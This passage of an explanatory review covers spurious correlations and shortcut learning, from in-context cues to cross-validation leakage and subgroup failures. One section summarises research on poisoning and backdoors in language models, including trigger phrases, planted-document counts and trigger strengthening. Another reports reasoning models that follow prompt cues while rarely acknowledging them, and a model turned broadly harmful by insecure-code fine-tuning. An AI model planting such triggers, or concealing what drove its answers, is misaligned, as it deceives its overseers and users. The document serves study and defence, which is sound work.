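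The general size of this effect remains uncertain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the theoretical results may not extend to more typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing also helps because a model can combine rare features it learned separately.

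### Planted documents in language models

For language models, most of the evidence comes from security research on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants text in the training data. The attacker often aims to create a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the training data included 250 planted documents, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers *fine-tuned* an existing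 model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples the attack needed.

A plausible explanation is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no counterexamples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) reports from a theoretical analysis that models which learn their own features can pick up a weaker trigger than models with fixed features, and that this advantage grows as the planted examples become rarer.

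The share of planted text matters more for other outcomes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures general language quality rather than response to a trigger, and finds that the damage grows roughly as a power of the share of corrupted text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted comments favouring one of two rival entities raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for that entity by 3 percentage points when they made up 0.001% of the training text, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8%.

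Later training can weaken these effects. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors remain after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the propaganda experiments, assistant training reduced the 18.6-point shift to 7.4 points. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the original shift.

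The planted-document studies are better evidence about dataset artefacts than about chance patterns. If a word is unrelated to a two-valued label, the chance that it appears with the same value in 250 independent documents is 1 in 2^249, so this will never happen by accident. It can easily happen when the documents are not independent, for example when 250 pages come from one website and share a template. Chance matches involve far fewer examples, as in the image experiments with one to three patterned images, where the measured effects were often small.

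### When clean data strengthens a false rule

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can strengthen a planted association, although one would expect them to dilute it or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

Their simplest experiment used MNIST. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them all "7". They fine-tuned a network on these images and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they later put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 additional images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the quantity of data did not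 cause the rise.

The same happened in small language models. In one experiment, 600 training examples paired requests from a user called Michael with obsolete bird names. After training on these alone, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael on other subjects had a 19th-century character. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names. The share for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another, but stayed low for other users.

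Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the planted examples, the trigger (the name Michael) always occurs together with the task (naming a bird), so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. Training favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight. The clean examples include the task without the old-fashioned answers, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In the model, the strength of the learned association, from 0 to 1, is

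L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists putting weight on the task and on the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives:

| Planted examples | Clean examples | Strength of the association |
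|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

With unlimited clean data, L approaches p/(p + c), which depends only on the number of planted examples. This agrees with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found, although their models learned the backdoor from a different kind of data.

The formula also implies that unrelated clean data has no effect, since q is then zero. Consistent with this, general instructions did not produce the association in the bird-name experiment. But the formula doesn't explain why one of the language models learned another association from about 50,000 planted examples without any clean data. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used only two small models, and the researchers constructed all the associations.

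If natural associations behave the same way, adding ordinary examples to a dataset could make an odd batch more harmful. Suppose a few dozen X-rays from one clinic all show a disease and have the same mark in the corner. Training a model on these X-rays alone wouldn't teach it to single out the mark, because every image shows the disease. But if the developer adds thousands of similar X-rays from healthy patients, none of which have the mark, the mark becomes an excellent predictor of the disease in the combined dataset.

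## Coincidences in prompts and small fine-tuning sets for language models

To sort film reviews with a language model, a user can put four reviews in the prompt, each followed by its label, and then add a fifth without one. The model will usually reply with a label of the same kind. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a prompt few-shot if it contains several examples, one-shot if it contains one, and zero-shot if it contains none.

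The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A coincidence in a fine-tuning set can therefore affect all the model's later answers, whereas one in a prompt can mislead the model only while it is working from that prompt.

### Four examples and a hundred incidental features

A film review has many incidental features, such as whether it contains a question mark, names an actor or begins with "I". With four examples, a feature that is present at random half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of matching the labels perfectly, in either direction. Out of 100 such features, all independent, an average of 12.5 will match all four labels. The expected number falls to 0.8 with eight examples and 0.003 with 16.

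Models often infer the intended task anyway, because they already have strong expectations about which rules are likely. These come from *pretraining*, the initial training on a huge body of text. That text contains countless reviews next to verdicts, but hardly any lists in which the verdict depends on question marks. One of the theories that *Foundations of Large Language Models* mentions treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, the examples change the odds between two rules, A and B, as follows:

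odds after = odds before × (probability of the labels under A / probability of the labels under B).

If both rules fit every label, the fraction is 1 and the odds remain as they were after pretraining. Suppose pretraining makes the sentiment rule 1,000 times as probable as each incidental rule. If 12 incidental rules happen to fit, the odds are then 1,000 to 12 in favour of sentiment. But if the intended rule is only ten times as probable as each of the others, as it might be for a company's private system of complaint codes, the odds are 12 to 10 in favour of an incidental rule. The risk of following an incidental rule is therefore higher for unusual tasks than for familiar ones.

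### When two rules fit equally well

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examined which rules a model tends to infer from prompts that two rules explain equally well. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight per label. In one case, the examples labelled "1" were positive film reviews and those labelled "0" were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 examples for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

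Si and colleagues tested the original GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and a version further trained to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as topic, length and punctuation. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the type of text (government documents or fiction) sometimes conflicted with whether the first sentence entailed the second. In those cases, the original version followed the type of text 88% of the time, and the instruction-trained version did so 29% of the time. For word overlap between the two sentences, the figures were 70% and 39%. Si and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have included similar tasks, but they reach no conclusion about how such preferences arise from pretraining.

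Strong expectations also make a model less likely to follow an unusual rule. In another experiment, to get the model to use the less obvious feature, the researchers replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that only this feature explained, so that only one of the two rules fitted them all. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-trained version followed that rule in about 52% of test cases, up from 31%. Adding a one-line explanation to each example, without changing the examples, raised the figure to 64%.

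Meaningful label words sometimes worked even better. When the labels named the type of text instead of being "0" and "1", the instruction-trained version followed the type of text 96% of the time. But labels that described sentence length made it slightly less likely to follow length. A developer with only a few examples can therefore make a model much more likely to use the intended rule by describing the task, though this helps less when the rule has little to do with meaning.

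### Label order and label frequency

The labels in a short prompt also form patterns by chance. If four labels are chosen by coin toss, only 6 of the 16 possible sequences split evenly, so one label is more common in almost two-thirds of prompts. The last two labels match half the time.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured the label that occurred most often in the prompt (*majority label bias*) and labels near the end of it (*recency bias*). For instance, a prompt whose last example was a negative review could push the model towards answering "negative". The model also favoured answers that were common words (*common token bias*).

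The order of the examples in a prompt still affects newer models' accuracy, though usually not by much. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they took ten sets of examples, put each set in ten different orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the examples changed.

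A standard deviation of two points means that the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about six points. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points, but the two results are hard to compare because their own prompts were fairly long, with 8 to 28 examples. They also found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another. This suggests that much of the effect is specific to the dataset and no general rule, such as putting the clearest examples last, would remove it.

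### Words and marks that coincide with the label

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, built a spurious correlation into prompts with four examples. They added a neutral word or sentence, such as "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with one label, then added the same words to test examples with the opposite label. If the model ignored the addition, its accuracy should hardly have changed.

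OPT-13B, an open model from 2022 with 13 billion parameters, normally classified 96% of one set of film reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by 34 points with the added sentence. On another set, adding a single word reduced the accuracy of GPT2-large, an older and smaller model, from 63% to 22%. Guessing would have been right half the time, so GPT2-large must have been relying on the word. In a further test with eight examples, the sentence reduced accuracy more when it appeared in one example than when it appeared in four. Every prompt has many features that occur in only one example. Most are less conspicuous than an out-of-place sentence, but Tang and colleagues also found a noticeable effect when the shared feature was a writing style, such as Shakespearean English.

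The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists other features that models pick up from examples in a prompt, including negation words, overlap between two texts, and the position of a passage.

Models that reason step by step before answering can make the same mistake. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave three such models easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option. The prompt ended with a harder question that had the square next to an option that could be wrong. They also tested six other cues, including a professor's opinion. The models typically switched to the suggested answer on 10% to 30% of questions because of the cues, compared with 1% to 5% from random variation.

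A model has some reason to follow the square. Squares placed at random in four questions with four options each would have only a 1 in 256 chance of marking every right answer, so the evidence that the square means something is fairly strong. The model has to weigh that evidence against its own knowledge of the subject. In one case, Google's Gemini model calculated the right answer and then chose the marked option, and its stated reason was that the examples set a format to follow. When the square changed an answer, the reasoning models acknowledged its influence only 17% to 35% of the time, and none of the other models did so more than 3% of the time.

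Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tried to train two small models not to follow cues in their prompts. They trained the models on 1,213 questions with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" to answer as they would without the hint, then tested other cues, including squares and wrongly labelled examples. In the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers overturned by a misleading hint fell by 51 percentage points with the most effective of four training methods. The average reduction for the other cues was 23 points. With the least effective method, the share fell by 20 points for the hint and did not fall for the other cues. Hints that pointed to the right answer lost about as much influence as misleading ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight but not to distinguish right hints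 from wrong ones.

In these measurements, the behaviour persisted in small models and in reasoning models from early 2025. They do not show how often it occurs in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Fine-tuning on a set with an accidental cue

Fine-tuning sets are usually larger than prompts, but they also contain more rare features. In a set of 200 reviews with evenly split labels, a word that occurs in five reviews has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring with only one label. If 500 words are that rare, about 31 of them will occur with only one label by chance.

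Researchers have mostly studied much stronger, planted cues. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with LoRA (*low-rank adaptation*), which saves computation by freezing the model's weights and training small additional matrices. The *rank* of these matrices determines how much they can learn. The researchers used IMDB, a standard collection with 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and inserted a date at a random place in every training review of one class and in none of the other. When they put a date in every test review, the model assigned 98% to 99% of them to the class that had carried dates in training, although half belonged to the other class.

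In a second experiment, only half of the reviews in one class had inserted tokens, but the tokens made up a tenth of the text. The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary reviews with accuracy on reviews that had the tokens in their usual class. For the smallest model, the tokens raised accuracy by 20 points at rank 1 and by 7 points at rank 64. A higher rank did not always reduce reliance on the tokens. With a single inserted token per review, it increased reliance, and on a set of common-sense questions it made little difference for some models and increased reliance for one.

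Cues can also affect which tools a model uses. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained on a mix of factual and mathematical questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In one experiment, the researchers added a made-up web index number to the factual questions, for which a web search is useful. When they later added it to mathematics problems, a measure of unnecessary searches rose by 20 points on one test and 39 on another. In the reverse experiment, they put code-related cues in the mathematics questions, and the use of Python on factual questions changed by only −0.3 to +3.8 points. Both experiments had the same imbalance in the training data, so a perfect match between cue and task does not guarantee that a model learns a shortcut.

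A cue can be a tone or an attitude instead of a word. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The same code with an educational framing did not have this effect. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to a malicious persona that all the examples in the first dataset shared, which training strengthened along with the insecure coding. They also found that a model fine-tuned on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts shifted to the right on unrelated political topics.

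To prevent this, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune a model once, find the direction in which each set of weights changed most, and then repeat the fine-tuning with that direction blocked. This removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter coding model and kept 98% of what it had learned about the task. It also more than halved the political shift. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and its error includes a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. It therefore applies better to a bias in how someone compiled the data than to a coincidence in a few examples.

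### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds to each prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a spurious cue in restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict a review's sentiment on a scale from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the topics the review mentioned, which made the cue easier to learn. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern, where relying on ambience would lead to wrong answers.

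Researchers tried six training instructions that told the model to give higher scores to reviews mentioning ambience, and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious cue. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a warning at test time that scores do not depend on the topic. Instructions about other things, such as food or shoe size, were much less effective. The method also worked in a second experiment, where the cue was food and the prompts did not list the topics.

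This is probably because the instruction already makes the model predict high scores for ambience, which leaves little loss for training to reduce by building the same link into the weights. Consistent with this, instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning worked better as inoculations, with a correlation of 0.90. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, apply this reasoning to the insecure code. They argue that the educational framing accounted for the flaws, so the model did not have to become malicious to produce them.

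The main limitation for chance patterns is that the developer has to know which pattern to name. Wichers and colleagues found that specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and a developer can't write a specific instruction about a coincidence they haven't noticed.

### Are larger models more susceptible?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on planted cues in prompts. Other results suggest that larger models rely on them less, and some studies contain evidence for both. The figures in the table are in percentage points, and higher numbers mean stronger effects.

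| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to a planted sentence, film reviews (Tang and colleagues) | OPT-1.3B: 21.8 | OPT-13B: 33.7 |
| The same for product reviews | OPT-1.3B: 49.8 | OPT-13B: 34.6 |
| Standard deviation across orders (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: 2.2 | Qwen2.5-7B: 1.2 |
| The same for another model family | Llama 3 1B: 1.8 | Llama 3 8B: 2.8 |
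| Accuracy gained from inserted tokens, rank 1 (Mateos Salles and colleagues) | OpenELM-270M: 18.5 | OpenELM-3B: 8.6 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure susceptibility. A model that is right 96% of the time on a two-way task has much more accuracy to lose than one that is right half the time, so larger models can look more susceptible when researchers measure a loss. They can look less susceptible when researchers measure how much a cue helps, because a model with 95% accuracy on ordinary reviews can gain at most five points. The tokens raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by less than one point, which may reflect high accuracy without them as well as resistance to them. Size was not reliable protection, since a model with 24 billion parameters gained 12 points.

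*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after fine-tuning on data with a spurious feature. On one instruction-following task, the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for the smallest model, 3.2 for the middle one and 4.2 for the largest, which was still the most accurate at 38%. When the models instead learned directly from example answers, again with 90% spurious examples, the largest was the least accurate, at 31% compared with 34% for the smallest.

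## Why ordinary tests miss the error

A rule that rests on a coincidence can score well on a held-out test set, even though it has no advantage on new examples. This can happen when the test set is too small to distinguish skill from luck, when the developer used the test examples while building the model, or when the test set contains the same artefacts as the training set.

### Luck in small test sets

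Suppose the developer of the wolf classifier tests it on three new photographs. If it relies on snow, it has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right.

When two classes are equally common, a score is significant at the one-sided 5% level if random guessing would do at least as well less than one time in 20. That takes 15 correct answers out of 20, 59 out of 100 or 527 out of 1,000. Fourteen out of 20 is 70%, but it is not enough, because random guessing gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time. The required share is roughly 1/2 + 0.82/√n, which is the earlier formula for a single word's labels with z = 1.645. When one class is more common, the required score is higher, because a model can do well by always choosing that class. If five scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a model that never reports one is right 99.5% of the time.

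Noise can also hide a weakness in a model that does better than guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of scoring 90% or more on 30 test examples.

Researchers with few examples are often reluctant to set any aside for testing, so they use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into equal parts called *folds*, usually five or ten, train a model on all but one fold and test it on the remaining one. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, then average the results. In *leave-one-out* cross-validation, each fold is a single example. Although every example is used for testing, the total is still small.

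Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, measured how far cross-validation scores can stray from a classifier's true accuracy. They generated 100 datasets of random numbers and divided each one arbitrarily into two classes, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. They then ran ten-fold cross-validation with three standard classifiers on samples of 24 to 500 examples. The scores scattered around 50%, and with fewer than 100 examples some reached 70% or more. Using five folds or repeating the procedure 20 times with different splits made little difference. Leave-one-out scores scattered more widely. They found similar scatter in brain recordings from eight people, four with arbitrary labels and four with labels for events that happened only after the recorded activity.

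In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) studied classifiers that had learned a real pattern. With about 100 examples, cross-validation overestimated the true accuracy by at least ten percentage points about 5% of the time, and underestimated it by at least ten points just as often. Even 100 independent test examples would give a margin of error of seven points. The median sample size in 642 brain-imaging studies was 89. Researchers often estimate the margin of error from how much the score varies between folds, but the folds share most of their training data, and in Varoquaux's simulations the estimated margin was at most 0.7 times the correct width.

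Varoquaux also found that brain-imaging studies with small samples tend to report higher accuracy than studies with large ones. One possible reason is that journals mostly publish successes, so small studies are published mainly when chance has raised their accuracy. Another is that large studies include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

### Choosing features before the split

A high score by luck becomes more likely with every model a developer tries. If 50 unrelated models all guess on the same 100 test examples, the best will score about 61% on average, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will pass the 5% significance threshold. Varoquaux reversed the labels in every second session of a set of brain scans, so that there was nothing to learn, and then tried almost 50 common ways of analysing them. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the highest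 was 71% with only four.

A developer can make the same mistake before testing any model, by using all the data to decide which features to keep. This is a form of *data leakage*, in which a model is influenced by information it shouldn't have during training, such as the test labels. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* contains the standard demonstration, and lecture slides from the University of Michigan use the same set-up, with 50 samples and 5,000 features. The features are random numbers unrelated to the labels, so the true error of any classifier is 50%. But when an analyst uses all 50 samples to pick the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels, then cross-validates a classifier on only those features, the estimated error is 3%.

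Cross-validation fails here because the 100 features match the labels by coincidence across the whole sample, including the part that later becomes the test fold. The classifier never trains on the test fold, but the analyst has already chosen features that match its labels.

The size of the error depends on the number of samples and the number of features kept. With n samples, an irrelevant feature in the top 2% separates the averages of two equal classes by about 5.4/√n standard deviations. For 50 samples, that is 0.76 for each feature. The separation grows with the square root of the number of features, so 100 of them together separate the classes by 7.6 standard deviations, enough for almost perfect classification. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of course notes on the textbook example, also gives an error of 3%, but for 200 people and the best 20 of 1,000 genes.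 That figure looks too low. By the same calculation, these 20 genes separate the classes by only 1.7 standard deviations, which implies an error of about 20%, still far below the true 50%.

Geneticists ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when they began to measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, warned that many researchers were using the available software without knowing the dangers. They simulated 20 patients with 6,000 random gene measurements each and assigned ten patients to each class. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, reports the results:

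| How the researchers estimated the error | Result on random data |
|---|---|
| Tested the model on its own training data | No errors in 98.2% of simulated datasets |
| Chose genes from all 20 patients, then cross-validated | No errors in 90.2% of simulated datasets |
| Chose genes again within each round of cross-validation | Median of 11 errors out of 20, with a range of 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating after choosing the genes was hardly better than not testing at all. The correct procedure removes the bias but not the noise, so the range in the last row is wide.

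Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the bias in two real datasets, one of 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes and one of 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes. With only three selected genes, the leaky error estimate was 6.5% for colon tissue and zero for leukaemia, while the corrected estimates were about 15% and 5%. The genes did contain real information, but less than the leaky estimates suggested.

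They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, which destroyed any real relation between genes and labels. With 128 selected genes, the leaky procedure still gave an average error close to zero, while the corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%. An error slightly below 50% is normal for these data because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, and randomly guessing "tumour" and "normal" in those proportions would be wrong 46% of the time.

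### The correct procedure

To avoid leakage, the developer must repeat every step that uses the labels inside each round of cross-validation. When the developer also has settings to choose, such as the number of features, this requires a second cross-validation inside the first, so the procedure is known as *nested cross-validation*:

1. Divide the examples into folds, keeping all examples from the same patient or other source together.
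2. Set one fold aside.
3. Using only the other folds, choose the features, compare settings by an inner cross-validation, and train the model.
4. Count the model's errors on the fold from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every fold, starting from scratch each time, and average the error rates.
6. Run the procedure from step 3 on all the examples to build the final model.

Each round may select different features. When there are thousands of genes to choose from, Ambroise and McLachlan expect the rounds to have at most a few selected genes in common. As Simon points out, the result is therefore an estimate for the whole model-building method, not for one particular list of genes.

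*The Elements of Statistical Learning* allows one exception, for screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 features that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is always safe. The test examples still influence which features are kept, so the estimate can be biased even if no labels leak. Screening inside each round, on the training examples alone, avoids this bias.

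Leakage is still common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed the literature and found 17 fields in which reviewers had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include several kinds of leakage, not just early feature selection, and don't give the share of all papers affected, because they cover only research that someone has checked.

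### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* estimates how high a procedure would score if the features and labels were unrelated:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data, including the choice of features, and record the cross-validated accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels randomly among the examples. If all of a patient's examples have the same label, shuffle the labels among patients instead.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled data and record the accuracy.
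4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real data) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If the real score is higher than all 99 shuffled scores, the p-value is 1/100. Because the test compares scores on held-out examples, it also works for overparameterized models.

Shuffling the labels can also reveal leakage if the developer repeats the feature selection after every shuffle. For the colon data, the leaky procedure gave almost no errors on shuffled labels, so a similar result on the real labels was no evidence of a relation between the features and the labels. If the developer uses the real labels to select features once, before shuffling, the shuffled scores will be too low and the score on the real labels will look significant.

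The thresholds of 15 out of 20 and 59 out of 100 are quicker to apply than permutation tests, but they assume independent test results, and cross-validation results aren't independent because the training sets overlap. Combrisson and Jerbi found in simulations that permutation tests gave only slightly stricter thresholds, but they also cite research advising against the simple formula for samples of fewer than about 100. The main drawback of permutation tests is that 999 shuffles require running the whole procedure 999 more times. Varoquaux searched Google Scholar for recent papers on decoding brain scans and found that only about 15% mentioned permutations.

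### A test set with the same artefacts

A permutation test cannot expose a dataset artefact. The watermark on the wolf pictures predicts the label in all pictures from the same agency and albums, so shuffling the labels would lower the score just as it would for a genuine pattern. A larger test set from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the same high score.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses photographs of faces to illustrate the problem. In one experiment, hair colour matched gender in the training set. When the researchers reversed the match in the test set, the model's answers also reversed. In another, everyone in the training set had black hair, so hair colour could not help predict the label, yet the model became less confident when everyone had grey hair. A test set drawn from the same source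 as the training set would have revealed neither fault, because its hair colours would have followed the same pattern.

Researchers therefore increasingly test models on data from elsewhere. Bell and Wang observe that models rarely generalize to such data. But the scores on these tests are usually averages, which can also be misleading.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a spurious correlation holds for 95% of test examples. A model that relies on it gets 99% of those right but only 20% of the exceptions, so its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 95%. A second model uses the core feature and gets 94% right in both groups. A developer who compares only the averages will choose the first model.

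Reporting accuracy for each group separately would show the difference, but each score would be noisier because it would come from fewer examples. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups and the test set has 30 examples per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 79% by chance. The developer therefore needs to confirm a low worst-group score on new examples from that group. The developer also has to know which groups to examine.

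In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups without defining them in advance. Earlier studies had found that models with higher accuracy on their original source usually have higher accuracy on a new source. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*, because the models fall along a rising line on a graph, and have often taken it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

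Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one. The training images came from four collections, and the researchers also tested the models on a fifth from a different hospital system. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the original four. The researchers then gave each of these images an adjustable weight and used gradient descent to find a subset with the lowest possible correlation. In a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on these images. Their advantage on the other 16,433 images was large enough to make the overall correlation positive.

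The table gives the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Examples from the new source | Largest subset where better models tended to do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
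| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife at another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Searching through so many possible subsets could produce a result by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected each subset using one set of models and measured the correlation with others. The negative correlation in the X-ray data changed in strength but remained when the two sets of models had no network types in common. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation. However, these checks used new models on the same images, so they don't establish that another batch of patients from the same hospital would contain a similar group.

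Some of the subsets had recognisable features. In the wildlife data, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. In the X-ray data, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or disorders of the pleura (the lining around the lungs).

In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. This is possible, but the correlations alone don't imply it. A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency across many models, so the model that ranks first on average may not rank last on the new data.

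The finding also did not hold for general-purpose vision-language models, which did the tasks without being trained specifically on these datasets. Their accuracy on the original data correlated with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with coefficients of 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the two sets may have been equally familiar to the models. Pretraining could have included both, since the datasets are public, or neither.

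### What each test can detect

| Test | Can it expose a chance pattern? | Can it expose a dataset artefact? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the training set | No | No |
| Cross-validation after choosing features on all the data | Rarely | No |
| Nested cross-validation with a permutation test | Yes, but with much noise in small samples | No |
| Fresh sample from the same source | Yes | No |
| Sample from another source | Yes | Yes, unless that source has the same artefact |

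Testing on both a fresh sample and an outside one helps to separate the two faults. Suppose a model scores 95% on the examples the developer used to choose it, 85% on new patients at the same hospital and 70% at another hospital. If each group is large, the first drop is probably due to coincidences and selection. The second may be due to artefacts, but it could also come from blurrier images, a different mix of diseases or doctors who apply the labels differently.

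None of these scores identifies the feature responsible. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, for example, describes a classifier of brain recordings that did no better than chance on external samples. That result is enough to reject the classifier, but it doesn't show what the classifier relied on. To find out, the developer has to change suspected features one at a time, and may not know which to suspect. Salaudeen and colleagues often couldn't identify the feature responsible in the subsets they found, and they doubt that every such feature can be described in words. They cite earlier research in which models predicted patients' race from chest X-rays using features that no one has yet been able to see.

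## Documented failures in medicine, science and image recognition

*Shortcut learning* is the usual name for cases in which a model scores well for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues collected cases from image recognition, medicine and language processing, and argued that they are all forms of one problem. Developers see correct answers and assume the model reached them the way a person would. Psychologists have made the same mistake with animals. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues describe, rats seemed to distinguish the colours of maze walls but were actually smelling the paint.

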